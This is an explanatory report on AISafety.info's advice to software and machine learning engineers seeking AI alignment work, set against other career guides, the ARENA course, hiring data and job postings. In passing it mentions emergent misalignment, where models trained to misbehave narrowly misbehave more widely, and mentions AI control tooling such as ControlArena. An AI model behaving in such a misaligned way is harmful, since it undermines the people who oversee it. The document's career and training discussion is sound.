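# AISafety.info's advice to software and machine learning engineers who want to work on AI alignment

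## What AISafety.info tells engineers

AISafety.info is a free website that answers questions about existential risk from AI, the danger that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, founded it. The site used to be called Stampy, which is now the name of its chatbot. Most of the answers explain arguments and concepts, but one group covers what a worried reader could do to help. Two answers in that group are for programmers: *How can I work toward AI alignment as a software engineer?* (the software entry) and *How can I do machine learning programming work* (the machine learning entry). Each is under 300 words.

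AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* narrows the site's subject to dangers on the scale of extinction, from future systems that can outsmart humans and that act against the intentions of their designers and users. This excludes people deliberately using AI to do harm. The career advice has the same narrow scope, so an engineer who makes a bank's lending model less biased may be doing something worthwhile, but it isn't what the site's writers mean by helping.

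### The site and its question tree

The home page, preserved as of March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, says that "a global team of specialists and volunteers" maintains the site. The writing has been concentrated in three-month Distillation Fellowships, in which a few paid editors improved and added answers, and in weekend write-a-thons for volunteers. By its soft launch in 2023, AISafety.info had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. In *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon*, StevenK (2023) also asked for volunteer editors and coders.

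AISafety.info's funding request, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, reports that two early grants, totaling about $100,000, paid for writing fellowships. It puts Miles in charge of quality control and Steven Kaas in charge of the editors. A community manager known as plex had held the project together for two and a half years. In the request, the team also worried that the project could fail by leading people into bad decisions. Spreading the AI safety community's common views might, for example, convince people that AI is powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. An obvious case would be an engineer who reads the site and then builds stronger AI, and the machine learning entry spends most of its length trying to prevent this.

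AISafety.info has since run short of money. The team wrote in an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, that "Stampy is about to die" and that a skeleton crew was getting by on $6,000 a month, half the usual spending. The shortage may explain any answers that look old.

The practical answers date from May 2023 (AISafety.info, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, 2023). AI risk had been in the news, and newcomers were overwhelming the services that gave personal advice. The announcement named several of these services, including 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and AI Safety Quest, which offers introductory calls. The team responded with 20 linked questions, drawn mostly from ideas by plex and two organisers in the AI safety community, Linda Linsefors and Severin Seehrich. A reader starts at "What can I do to help?", chooses between small steps, a career change and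 sorting out their own life first, and then clicks through to policy, outreach, grantmaking or research. The software and machine learning questions are the last two on the list, next to separate questions for people who want to do experimental work or who already have a research idea or coding project in mind. Neither entry therefore had to cover everything a programmer might need, which partly excuses how brief they are.

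The wording described below comes from a development copy of the site, which holds the software entry as stored in October 2024 and the machine learning entry as stored in June 2026. The team can revise any answer through a shared document, so the public site may now differ.

### Job titles

AISafety.info uses several job titles without explaining them. A software engineer builds and maintains programs of any kind. A machine learning engineer builds and maintains systems that learn from data, which means preparing the data, training models and keeping the training code running. Neither job necessarily involves work on safety.

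*AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, divides researchers mainly into research leads, who propose projects, manage people and set the direction, and research contributors, who carry the projects out. Research engineers count as contributors because they build and run a team's experiments. Leads need judgement about which questions are worth asking, and the vast majority have a PhD. Contributors to experimental work need to be very good programmers, but often don't need a PhD. At some large companies the roles have become less distinct, and a contributor can become a lead. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good in general, but gives more weight to how well the person fits the role.

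A software engineer can therefore become a research engineer without first becoming a scientist. 80,000 Hours suggests that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles straight away, even without a background in machine learning, though one helps.

The term "capabilities work" also matters for both entries. It means work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. Machine learning engineers use much the same skills for capabilities work and alignment work, sometimes in the same building, so you can infer very little about which kind someone does from their skill at training models.

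### The software entry

AISafety.info says that alignment jobs for software engineers attract many applicants because so many people who care about alignment are already software engineers. According to the site, some of these jobs could do a lot to reduce existential risk, but readers shouldn't be surprised if they find one hard to get. It points them to the 80,000 Hours job board for openings.

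AISafety.info suggests three ways to learn: working in industry as a machine learning engineer, taking courses like fast.ai (a practical online introduction to machine learning), or talking to people at conferences. The industry job should be one where the work "definitely doesn't lead to capabilities advances". This is a strict standard, and the site gives no examples of jobs that meet it. Training a model to spot faulty parts on a production line would probably qualify and speeding up the training of large language models would not, but many industry jobs fall somewhere between the two.

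AISafety.info gives more specific advice on getting hired. Applicants should show exceptional value through their skills and projects, and it can help to pick one company and learn the tools it uses. They can also build something that company would have found useful recently. This is sensible because an outsider can often work out from a team's published work what it needed last year, but can't see what it needs today. AISafety.info also recommends applying early, since applicants who are rejected learn how the process works and can apply again later.

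For hobby projects and volunteer posts, AISafety.info next suggests the calls run by Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit and volunteer community. Its newer volunteering page describes the calls as monthly and the projects as online "field-building", meaning work that helps the AI safety community grow, such as the directory AISafety.com. The page also features Mateusz Bagiński, who had some software engineering skills and joined the AISafety.info team in September 2022. An engineer who takes this route is likely to end up improving websites and services for the field. That work can be useful, but the software entry doesn't distinguish it from running alignment experiments.

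Engineers can also earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating part of the income. AISafety.info acknowledges that alignment projects have more funding than they once did, but says donations can still do a lot of good, especially when the donor personally knows capable people or promising projects that nobody has funded yet. The reasoning seems to be that large funders can't know every promising person, and a friend might know one they missed. The case is therefore weaker for an engineer without such contacts.

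The entry ends by suggesting that readers who want more help join a call with AI Safety Quest, talk to 80,000 Hours, or read *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. The team built the question tree because AI Safety Quest, 80,000 Hours, and others had more requests than they could handle, so it is a little awkward that this branch ends by sending readers back to those two organizations.

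### The machine learning entry

In the second answer, the writers say that jobs are competitive here too and that the advice for software engineers "applies here as well". They also think a lot of machine learning work "probably increases existential risk by advancing capabilities". They are especially wary of engineers who keep doing harmful work because of "a vague plan to stay in the ML area" and perhaps switch to safety at some point.

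AISafety.info suggests that engineers who work at an AI organisation try to join its alignment team or do something else about existential risk. It gives DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) as an example of a company that tends to let people switch from capabilities work to alignment. It says engineers who see no way to apply their skills to alignment could save money to take time off for their own projects later, or donate it.

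That last suggestion is unclear, because the money to save or donate may well come from the capabilities job that the writers have just called harmful. They might mean that an engineer in such a job should do what good they can with the pay for a limited time, or that a large enough donation makes up for the harm. They don't say how large it would have to be or how to work that out. The software entry, by contrast, presents earning to give as a good choice in its own right, since a well-paid programming job need not involve AI.

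AISafety.info recommends that engineers with "runway", meaning enough savings to leave a job, contribute to open-source projects at EleutherAI, a research group that develops language models in the open. Doing so would build their skills and give them something to show employers. Because some open projects advance capabilities, the site advises newcomers to ask people at EleutherAI how a given project contributes before joining it. This works only if those people can tell whether their own projects advance capabilities and are willing to say so.

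### ARENA, training and the newer career page

The software entry has only one sentence about training programs for alignment-related software engineering, which is that they "are sometimes run". It doesn't mention ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which seems an obvious fit because it is a four- to five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. The entry also doesn't list research engineer roles.

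AISafety.info's *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* describes five programs. AI Safety Fundamentals is an eight-week introduction that takes about five hours of reading and discussion a week. AI Safety Camp puts participants on a team with a research lead. SERI MATS, the mentoring program now known as MATS, pairs participants with an established researcher. The other two are a program for researchers who study complex behaviour in nature and society, and a university course at Berkeley. None of the five is mainly an engineering course, and ARENA is again missing. For current information, the site refers readers to AISafety.com, a partner project. Its team announced a list of recurring programs alongside its calendar of upcoming ones in *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*.

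The software entry advises engineers to consult 80,000 Hours, which recommends ARENA's course and curriculum as a strong foundation for empirical safety research and engineering. An engineer who follows that advice has a fair chance of hearing about ARENA.

AISafety.info also has a newer career page, laid out differently from the question tree. It describes three paths: alignment research, AI governance, and field-building. For each, it explains what the work is, why it matters, who might suit it and what to do next. Software engineers have no path of their own, but the page lists enjoying programming as one sign of a good fit for alignment research and includes software engineering among the communications roles under field-building. For research and governance, the first step is to read the matching 80,000 Hours career review, which takes about an hour. For all three paths, the page then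 suggests a free call with AI Safety Quest and another with 80,000 Hours, noting that 80,000 Hours doesn't accept everyone who applies.

### Other advice, and how independent it is

Several other guides cover the same ground. The 80,000 Hours career review is the longest. It combines a salary figure from 2020 and a headcount of the field from 2022 with links to much more recent interviews. 80,000 Hours also published *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources, in June 2025.

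BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, writes for engineers who already have experience. One of its guides encourages them to build and repair the tools that safety researchers use. Another, for graduates of its technical course, walks them through a first project that takes less than a week. A third, *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, tells people with a strong portfolio or strong technical skills to apply for jobs before doing a project. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the programming tools and mathematics the job needs and rates ARENA's curriculum very highly.

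These guides agree on a good deal, but they draw on each other, so their agreement doesn't show that the advice is well established. AISafety.info refers readers to the 80,000 Hours job board, career reviews and advisers. The 80,000 Hours list of resources refers readers to AISafety.info for project ideas, as well as to ARENA, EleutherAI and a BlueDot course. 80,000 Hours also recommends Rob Miles's videos in its career review, and BlueDot Impact refers its readers to an 80,000 Hours career review.

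AISafety.info and 80,000 Hours also share a source, the Rogers-Smith guide. AISafety.info's software entry recommends it, and 80,000 Hours says it based its review "in large part" on it. Both groups suggest fast.ai, but their agreement reflects the beliefs of one circle of advisers, so it should raise a reader's confidence only a little. AISafety.info's team would probably not object to this reading, since they say the site should reflect what AI safety researchers in general think.

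Employers are a better check because they know whom they hire. 80,000 Hours reports some of what hiring teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic look for, and that information comes from outside this group of advisers. Disagreements among the advisers are also informative, given how much they share, and the sharpest is about where to learn. 80,000 Hours thinks the leading AI companies are probably the best places to become a good machine learning engineer, though it notes the risk of doing harm there. The software entry's condition would rule out most jobs at those companies.

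## Learning the skills through self-study, industry jobs and ARENA

The advisers also disagree about how much an engineer needs to learn before applying. AISafety.info doesn't say how much fast.ai study or industry experience is enough. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer could apply now, while other people might need several years to build their skills. BlueDot Impact tells engineers they can contribute without spending hundreds of hours on machine learning. The Effective Altruism Forum guide to becoming a research engineer recommends allowing about a year for learning and job hunting together.

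The advisers disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. BlueDot Impact is thinking of someone who makes an experiment built for one graphics processor run on many, or who works out why half of an evaluation (a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do) failed overnight. That person needs the basics of machine learning and can ask the researchers about the rest. BlueDot advises picking one paper or question and learning just enough to deal with it. It says people who want to invent new training methods or lead research need to learn far more. The guide's author admits to being neither an engineer nor a safety researcher and relied on feedback from seven other people, so the advice is secondhand, though it seems sensible.

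80,000 Hours' claim is also narrower than it first appears, because it depends on what "strong" means. Andy Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) set the bar at being able to write a pull request (a proposed code change) for a major machine learning library. Many working programmers couldn't do that without preparation.

### Teaching yourself

For people who do need to study, 80,000 Hours recommends starting with Python, the language most machine learning engineers use. A software engineer can probably learn this quickly. The next step is mathematics, mainly calculus and linear algebra, with some probability. 80,000 Hours considers mathematics much less important than programming and practical machine learning. It recommends textbooks and courses mostly for their exercises, since people get good at mathematics by solving problems.

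The learner then moves on to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. 80,000 Hours suggests 3Blue1Brown's video series, an online textbook and introductory courses such as fast.ai. It also recommends learning PyTorch, a widely used package for building neural networks. A common first exercise is to train a small network to recognise handwritten characters. After the basics, 80,000 Hours suggests studying transformers (the design behind today's language models) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

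The sequence also includes reading about AI safety. Some engineering jobs barely require it, but 80,000 Hours thinks it helps people get hired and judge whether their work might do harm. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how long the whole sequence takes, but advises finding out what a particular job requires before putting hundreds of hours into machine learning, which is fairly close to BlueDot's advice.

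AISafety.info's suggestion of fast.ai now looks a little dated. 80,000 Hours still includes the course in its career review but left it off its June 2025 list of resources. The courses on that list are ARENA's curriculum, BlueDot's alignment course, Andrej Karpathy's Zero to Hero, Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum and a Google course. The list isn't meant to be complete, so the omission isn't a rejection. But fast.ai concentrates on practical applications, whereas an engineer who wants to study language models will eventually have to build one, which ARENA and Karpathy both teach.

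Hilton's curriculum is a harder choice. 80,000 Hours calls it "probably very challenging without mentorship" in a career review whose author discloses a family tie to Hilton. 80,000 Hours also finds that many of the people it talks to try to learn on their own, and many of them struggle without structure or a mentor.

### Learning in an industry job

AISafety.info and 80,000 Hours both advise learning on the job, and this advice is older than either AISafety.info answer. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition*, a 2019 post about moving from software engineering into safety research, Carey thought that a couple of years of less prestigious industry work gave someone a fair chance of a research engineer role at a top academic lab. Those who didn't get such a role could fall back on ordinary machine learning jobs.

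An industry job pays people while they learn, and colleagues review their code, which is hard to arrange when studying alone. But the employer decides what they work on. Someone could spend two years building fraud detection for a bank, which would easily meet AISafety.info's condition about capabilities, without ever looking inside a language model or writing an evaluation. They would be a better engineer but still have most of the safety-specific material to learn.

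### Getting into ARENA

ARENA teaches that material, but applicants first have to get through three stages: a form that should take no more than 90 minutes, a coding test and an online interview. ARENA has described the test as "Leetcode-style", after a website of short programming puzzles. Experienced engineers may need to practise, since most programming jobs involve few such puzzles.

ARENA's application process is slow. Applications for ARENA 8.0 opened on 24 February 2026, the coding test ran until 5 April, and decisions went out on 15 April. The course began on 25 May, three months after applications opened.

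ARENA selects mainly for technical ability, especially in Python, and for how likely someone is to work on safety rather than general AI development. Applicants also need some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and a clear idea of how the course would help them contribute. ARENA sends successful applicants about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises.

ARENA pays for travel, visas, housing and food but doesn't pay a stipend. An engineer with a job would need to take about a month of leave or quit.

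### What participants build

Participants work full-time at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several safety organisations and training programs. A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, and ARENA uses the answers to pair them with people they work well with.

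The optional first week covers neural networks. Participants write some of the basic operations themselves, such as the convolutions that image-recognition networks use to pick out patterns. They also learn how training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. Most people attend even if they already know some of the material, and only two of those who started ARENA 8.0 skipped it.

In the week on transformers and interpretability, participants build their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then learn to study how such models work inside. In one exercise, they trace which parts of a model lead it to complete "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". They also train linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. This was the most popular week of ARENA 8.0, but some participants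 got through only about half of the intended material.

In the reinforcement learning week, participants first write agents that learn from rewards in simple simulated environments. They then apply similar methods to language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer.

Participants spend the evaluations week making a multiple-choice test and running it on current models. They use Inspect, a free software library from the UK AI Security Institute, and get language models to help write the questions. They also build an agent, a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. They can also choose to study AI control, which covers methods for preventing harm even if a model is misaligned.

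In ARENA's final week, each participant does a small research project, usually reproducing the results of a published paper and sometimes extending them. The week also includes career talks and conversations with former participants who now work in safety.

ARENA keeps changing its curriculum, and in 2026 it added a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises that take one or two days each. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at a narrow task makes it behave badly more widely. When ARENA asked the 8.0 group what else to teach, working with AI coding agents was among the most common requests, which suggests the course had fallen behind how engineers now work.

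### What happened to the ARENA 8.0 group

ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It first says in its report that it made 30 offers (an acceptance rate of 5.3%), but later that it selected 35 people (6.1%), eight of whom couldn't attend. The figure of 35 fits better, since subtracting those eight leaves the 27 people who started. One left partway through, and 26 finished.

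ARENA asked participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before the course and on its last day. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations, and from 4.3 to 7.0 for PyTorch. The gains were larger on some specific tasks, such as building one standard kind of reinforcement learning agent, where confidence rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

These numbers probably reflect real learning, since it would be strange to spend a month on such exercises and not improve. It's harder to say how much participants learned, because people often misjudge a subject they haven't studied yet. After the sixth course, some participants told ARENA that their ratings understated their progress, because they hadn't known at the start how much they were missing. In the 8.0 group, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low at the start, which would make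 the gains look too big. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could measure progress more reliably by setting a similar technical test before and after the course.

Participants also estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. This is the sum of their estimates for the four taught weeks and leaves out the final project, so the fair comparison is with four weeks of teaching rather than five. The estimates differ a lot by subject:

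| Subject, each taught in one week | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 |

An engineer who mainly wants to build evaluations loses little by studying the evaluations material on their own. Teaching seems to save the most time on reinforcement learning. One participant valued ARENA's speed less than the fact that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

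On the last day of the course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had arranged them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Eight more were applying for safety jobs, five planned to apply and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA calls this "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", which seems too strong, because by the last day the course had led to only two hiring processes and no reported job offers.

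Five weeks is too short to expect many job offers, and some may have come later, but ARENA's main survey stops on the last day. There is also no comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a useful one, since they were probably about as capable and as interested in safety. Checking on both groups a year later could show how much difference the course had made. In its calls for applicants, ARENA mentions alumni who became safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but it doesn't say how many.

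### Fewer software engineers

Competition for places has increased, and the latest group for which ARENA has reported results contained few software engineers. The table compares four courses, with software engineers counted by their occupation when they joined.

| Course | Applications | Selected | Participants | Software engineers | Holding or pursuing a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | about 350 | 33 (9%) | 28 | 4 | 11 |
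| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | about 280 | 31 (11%) | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | about 370 | 34 (9%) | 29 | 7 | 7 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 35 (6%) | 26 | 1 | 12 |

The drop from seven software engineers to one overstates the change. Four people in the 8.0 group had worked as software engineers for more than a year, compared with seven in the 7.0 group, so some former engineers had already moved on. Eight of the 26 were in safety work or fellowships when they arrived. The groups are small, and the number of engineers has risen as well as fallen.

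ARENA doesn't give the backgrounds of everyone who applied, so the fall could mean that fewer engineers applied or that more of them lost out to people with doctorates. When the share of PhDs rose in 2025, ARENA said this was unintended and might be due to its preference for applicants who had already engaged seriously with AI safety. Engineers can start engaging with the field before they apply, for example by reading the research and trying a small project.

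### Using ARENA's material without a place

At least 94% of applicants to ARENA 8.0 didn't get a place, but the curriculum is free online. ARENA published its materials because it had far more applicants than it could take, and it runs a Slack group for people studying independently. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), the first four chapters contained 28 sets of exercises as of August 2026, including 12 on transformers and interpretability. BlueDot recommends the curriculum as a good place to start for engineers who decide they want more machine learning.

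The harder part of studying alone is finishing. ARENA's estimate of 9.6 weeks assumes that people would finish, and many might not. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's material, offers some evidence. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes its first course, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks and studied about three and a half hours in a typical week, so most could keep their jobs.

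TARA accepted 21 of its 46 applicants, and 19 finished. On average, those 19 estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%, and nine estimated it at 30% or less. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed a taught course and may already have preferred learning with others. TARA also covered less than ARENA, leaving out reinforcement learning, and the organisers calculated that the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at their pace. Still, meeting regularly with other people seems to help a lot. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to everyone who finished, which may have helped too.

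TARA also followed up with graduates after the course ended and reports that nine of the 15 it tracked from 2025 had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. That is encouraging, but a fellowship is often another stage of training, and graduates who found a position may have been more likely to reply. If the 15 all came from the first course and none of the other four finishers found a position, the share would fall from 60% to 47%. TARA had no comparison group, and it published the figure in an advertisement for its next course.

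The program is growing. Yanni Kyriacos reported in *Quick takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026. For the second round, it considered 12 cities, from Auckland to Delhi. Engineers elsewhere could copy the format with a few friends, though they would have to find their own teaching assistant.

### How long the move takes

ARENA's estimate of 9.6 weeks comes to about 380 hours if its participants were thinking of 40-hour weeks. BlueDot says engineers can often avoid this much study. For those who do it full-time, it would take less than a quarter of the year allowed in the Effective Altruism Forum guide, leaving the rest for projects, applications and waiting for replies. An engineer who studies only in the evenings would need much of the year for the learning alone.

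80,000 Hours gives the widest range for how long this takes. It has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that building the skills could take several years. A strong programmer who already knows some machine learning will probably be near the short end, and someone who first has to find an industry job and learn there will be near the long end.

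Waiting for a course can use up a lot of this time. Going by the participants' own estimate, someone who applied to ARENA 8.0 on the day applications opened and studied the free material full-time from then on would have finished about three weeks before the course began.

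## Projects, open-source work and getting hired

Someone waiting for a course to start could use the time to make something to show employers. AISafety.info's entry for software engineers suggests choosing a company and building something it would have found useful, or volunteering. Its entry for machine learning engineers suggests contributing to EleutherAI's open-source projects.

### AISafety.info's suggestions today

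Most of the services behind these suggestions still seem to be running. 80,000 Hours has kept its job board, and announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Alignment Ecosystem Development still advertises its volunteer calls, and 80,000 Hours was still recommending EleutherAI in June 2025. EleutherAI's best-known software is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs a model through standard benchmarks. An experienced programmer could probably help maintain it without first learning to train models.

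AISafety.info presents EleutherAI as an option for people who can afford to quit their jobs, but open-source work doesn't usually require quitting. BlueDot gives the example of Anthony Duong, who spent a few weekends fixing issues in the research tool TransformerLens.

AISafety.info's list of project ideas, *What are some exercises and projects I can try?*, is partly out of date. It includes a contest that ended in May 2023 and application questions from the winter 2022 round of MATS. A list of student projects that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote in 2021 may be less dated. The projects are about software engineering in general, and AISafety.info recommends them for people who want engineering careers in safety.

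### BlueDot's more specific suggestions

BlueDot Impact names the tools that researchers use and suggests ways to improve them:

| Tool | What it does | A way to start |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Gives a model test questions or tasks and helps analyse its responses | Fix an open issue |
| inspect-evals | Supplies ready-made evaluations, so a researcher can run a standard test with one line of code | Add a benchmark from the list of open issues |
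| ControlArena | Uses Inspect to test methods of AI control | Fix an open issue |
| TransformerLens | Lets researchers examine a model's internal activity without writing their own code for it | Fix an open issue |
| NNsight | Gives researchers access to the insides of models too large for their own machines | Try it and look for gaps |

BlueDot also suggests making evaluation runs more reliable. A run may send thousands of questions to a company's model over the internet, and if some requests time out, part of the results will be missing. An engineer can make the program retry the failed questions and build a dashboard that shows which ones failed and why. Backend engineers, who build the parts of a service that users don't see, do this kind of work all the time.

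Engineers who want to get closer to research can reproduce one finding from a paper and then change one variable. They might take a safety technique that worked on GPT-4 and test it on Claude. Changing only one thing makes it easier to tell why the result changed. Engineers can also repair the code published with a paper so that others can run it.

BlueDot thinks someone can finish a first project in 20 to 40 hours, and advises fixing two to five issues or choosing a paper with working code. It suggests spending at least one full day of that time on the write-up. One reader objected that finding a paper whose code is broken, but not too badly, could use up much of the week. That seems right, and fixing listed issues avoids the problem.

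### What a project shows an employer

BlueDot Impact calls an excellent project one of the strongest hiring signals, based on conversations with hiring managers in government, nonprofits and AI companies. Several managers told BlueDot they had fast-tracked candidates or made them offers because of a project. BlueDot runs its own project program, so it has some reason to favor projects, but the claim is plausible.

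Other interviews are less encouraging. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They relied most on having worked with the candidate directly, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. They found this far more informative than interviews or even publications. Some thought a three-month fellowship project was often too short to show whether someone could work independently. If so, a one-week project can't show it either, and is more likely to lead to an interview than a job.

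It can also be hard to find out which projects would impress employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One had a decade of product experience and had heard the usual advice to build something, but nobody could say what kind of project would impress an employer, or which employer.

Contributing to a tool that an employer maintains avoids some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute builds Inspect, and its *Software Engineer* posting lists working with the open-source community on Inspect as a possible task. Someone who fixes several issues in Inspect is already doing a small part of that job, probably in front of people who could later vouch for them. This is also a good way to follow AISafety.info's advice about building what a company would have used, because the list of open issues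 shows what the team needs now.

### Two old hiring tests

80,000 Hours gives two rough tests of whether an engineer is ready to apply. Both are several years old, and passing either was only supposed to get someone an interview.

In a May 2022 hiring post, DeepMind's alignment teams said they were probably interested in interviewing anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. If that means 200 to 300 hours, it is five to eight weeks of full-time work. This test applied only to research engineers. DeepMind was also hiring software engineers, who needed experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases but not with machine learning.

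80,000 Hours attributes the other test to a hiring manager at Anthropic. It almost certainly comes from Andy Jones, who worked there and asked in 2021 whether an engineer could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 review of software engineering, this became writing a new feature or fixing just "a bug". Its career review of technical research asks for a "complex" feature or a fix for a "very serious" bug, and this stricter wording could put off people Jones wanted to hear from.

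In the second half of Jones's test, which both 80,000 Hours versions leave out, he asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future and wanted a nuanced answer. An engineer who practises only for the coding half could be unprepared for this question.

### What employers ask for now

More recent job postings are a better guide. The table compares the Inspect job with five others. Two are from AI companies, Google DeepMind (*Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, 2026) and Anthropic (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026). One is from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute. The last two are also from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Research Engineer* (2026) is for a team studying AI's effects on society, and *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is for the institute's Alignment Red Team.

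| Role | Engineering | Machine learning | Research experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Three years in software, machine learning engineering or machine learning research | Training large models is a plus | Work with research teams; safety research is a plus |
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer | Significant software, machine learning or research engineering | Experience with language models is a plus | Some empirical AI research and familiarity with safety research |
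| FAR.AI, research engineer | Significant software engineering, or experience applying machine learning | A plus for software engineers | Publications are a plus |
| AI Security Institute, software engineer | Production-quality code and Python | A plus | None required |
| AI Security Institute, societal impacts | Maintainable Python, plus data, machine learning or web development | Enough to understand recent papers | Work on a collaborative research team |
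| Alignment Red Team | At least a year of professional Python | Strong experience | One substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment |

None of these postings repeats the old tests. Google DeepMind accepts three years of ordinary software development, but it also requires experience with research teams, which was not part of its 2022 test. Anthropic looks for some research experience, though it tells candidates they don't need every skill on the list. A good software engineer with no research background could meet the stated requirements for the FAR.AI and Inspect jobs, but would miss at least one requirement for each of the other jobs. FAR.AI's posting is undated and mentions models from 2025, so its requirements may have changed.

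Job titles aren't a reliable guide to the requirements. In another posting, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind asks for extensive research experience with deep learning, such as a PhD. Employers also use postings to describe their ideal candidate, and may hire someone who doesn't fit the description.

### A backend engineer's first month

Consider an engineer who has spent five years building backend systems in Java and has never trained a model. The advisers would have this person do rather different things in the first month:

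- **AISafety.info** would have them look through the job board, choose a company, learn its tools and start building something it could have used. They would also apply early and perhaps begin fast.ai. If they had savings, the machine learning entry might have them quit and join an EleutherAI project.
- **80,000 Hours** would tell them to apply for research contributor roles immediately if they are a strong engineer. Otherwise, they would start with Python and move on to mathematics and deep learning, which would take much longer than a month.
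- **BlueDot** would have them start applying, ask safety organisations where they need engineering help, and finish and publish a one-week project.
- **DeepMind's 2022 test** would have them reproduce a paper. After a month of full-time work, they would probably still be doing it.

The Effective Altruism Forum guide to becoming a research engineer advises engineers to first decide which problems they care about and start meeting people who work on them.

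The advice conflicts most on whether to study, build or apply first. Applying early does little harm to later chances, since BlueDot reports that employers don't penalise people for reapplying. But it can take a lot of time. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. It therefore makes sense for engineers to apply first for jobs whose requirements they already meet.

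For the Java engineer, that probably means FAR.AI, if it is hiring. FAR.AI prefers Python but accepts experience in any object-oriented language, including Java, and its hiring process starts with a 72-minute programming test. The UK institute selects for Python, so the engineer could spend two weeks learning it by fixing issues in Inspect and then apply there. The engineer could spend the last week on a small replication, which would start to build the research experience Anthropic wants but fall far short of the substantial project the Alignment Red Team requires.

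AISafety.info's advice to focus on one company also conflicts with BlueDot's advice to approach many. Working on Inspect is a reasonable compromise because other organisations use it too, so the effort isn't wasted if the institute rejects the applicant.

### Whether engineers are scarce

AISafety.info tells engineers to expect a lot of competition, but slightly older advice described a shortage of strong engineers. In 2021, Jones wrote that a lack of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other organisations felt they had the same problem. In 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that many organisations struggled to hire excellent engineers. The experts it consulted expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck in safety research for many years.

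A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the field was short of engineers, since the world has so many talented ones. They thought the shortage was of people who could find research directions that reduce the risk and then lead projects on them. But they said engineers might still be scarce because organisations with dangerous information can't hire just anyone.

Later evidence mostly supports the commenter. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, the large AI companies wanted experienced people with machine learning backgrounds to clear a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, Teichman found that a major bottleneck was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Suppose a team's only senior researcher can supervise three people and already does. Even if the team has the money for a fourth, it will wait for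 someone who can work alone, because a person who needs guidance would leave the senior researcher less time for the others.

This helps explain why a job can attract hundreds of applicants and still stay empty for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports both, including 670 applications for one special projects role. But supervision can't be the whole explanation, because one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Others have trouble judging experience from outside the field. Many of the people interviewed weren't engineers, so these problems may be less severe in engineering, where a coding test can remove some of the doubt about a candidate's ability.

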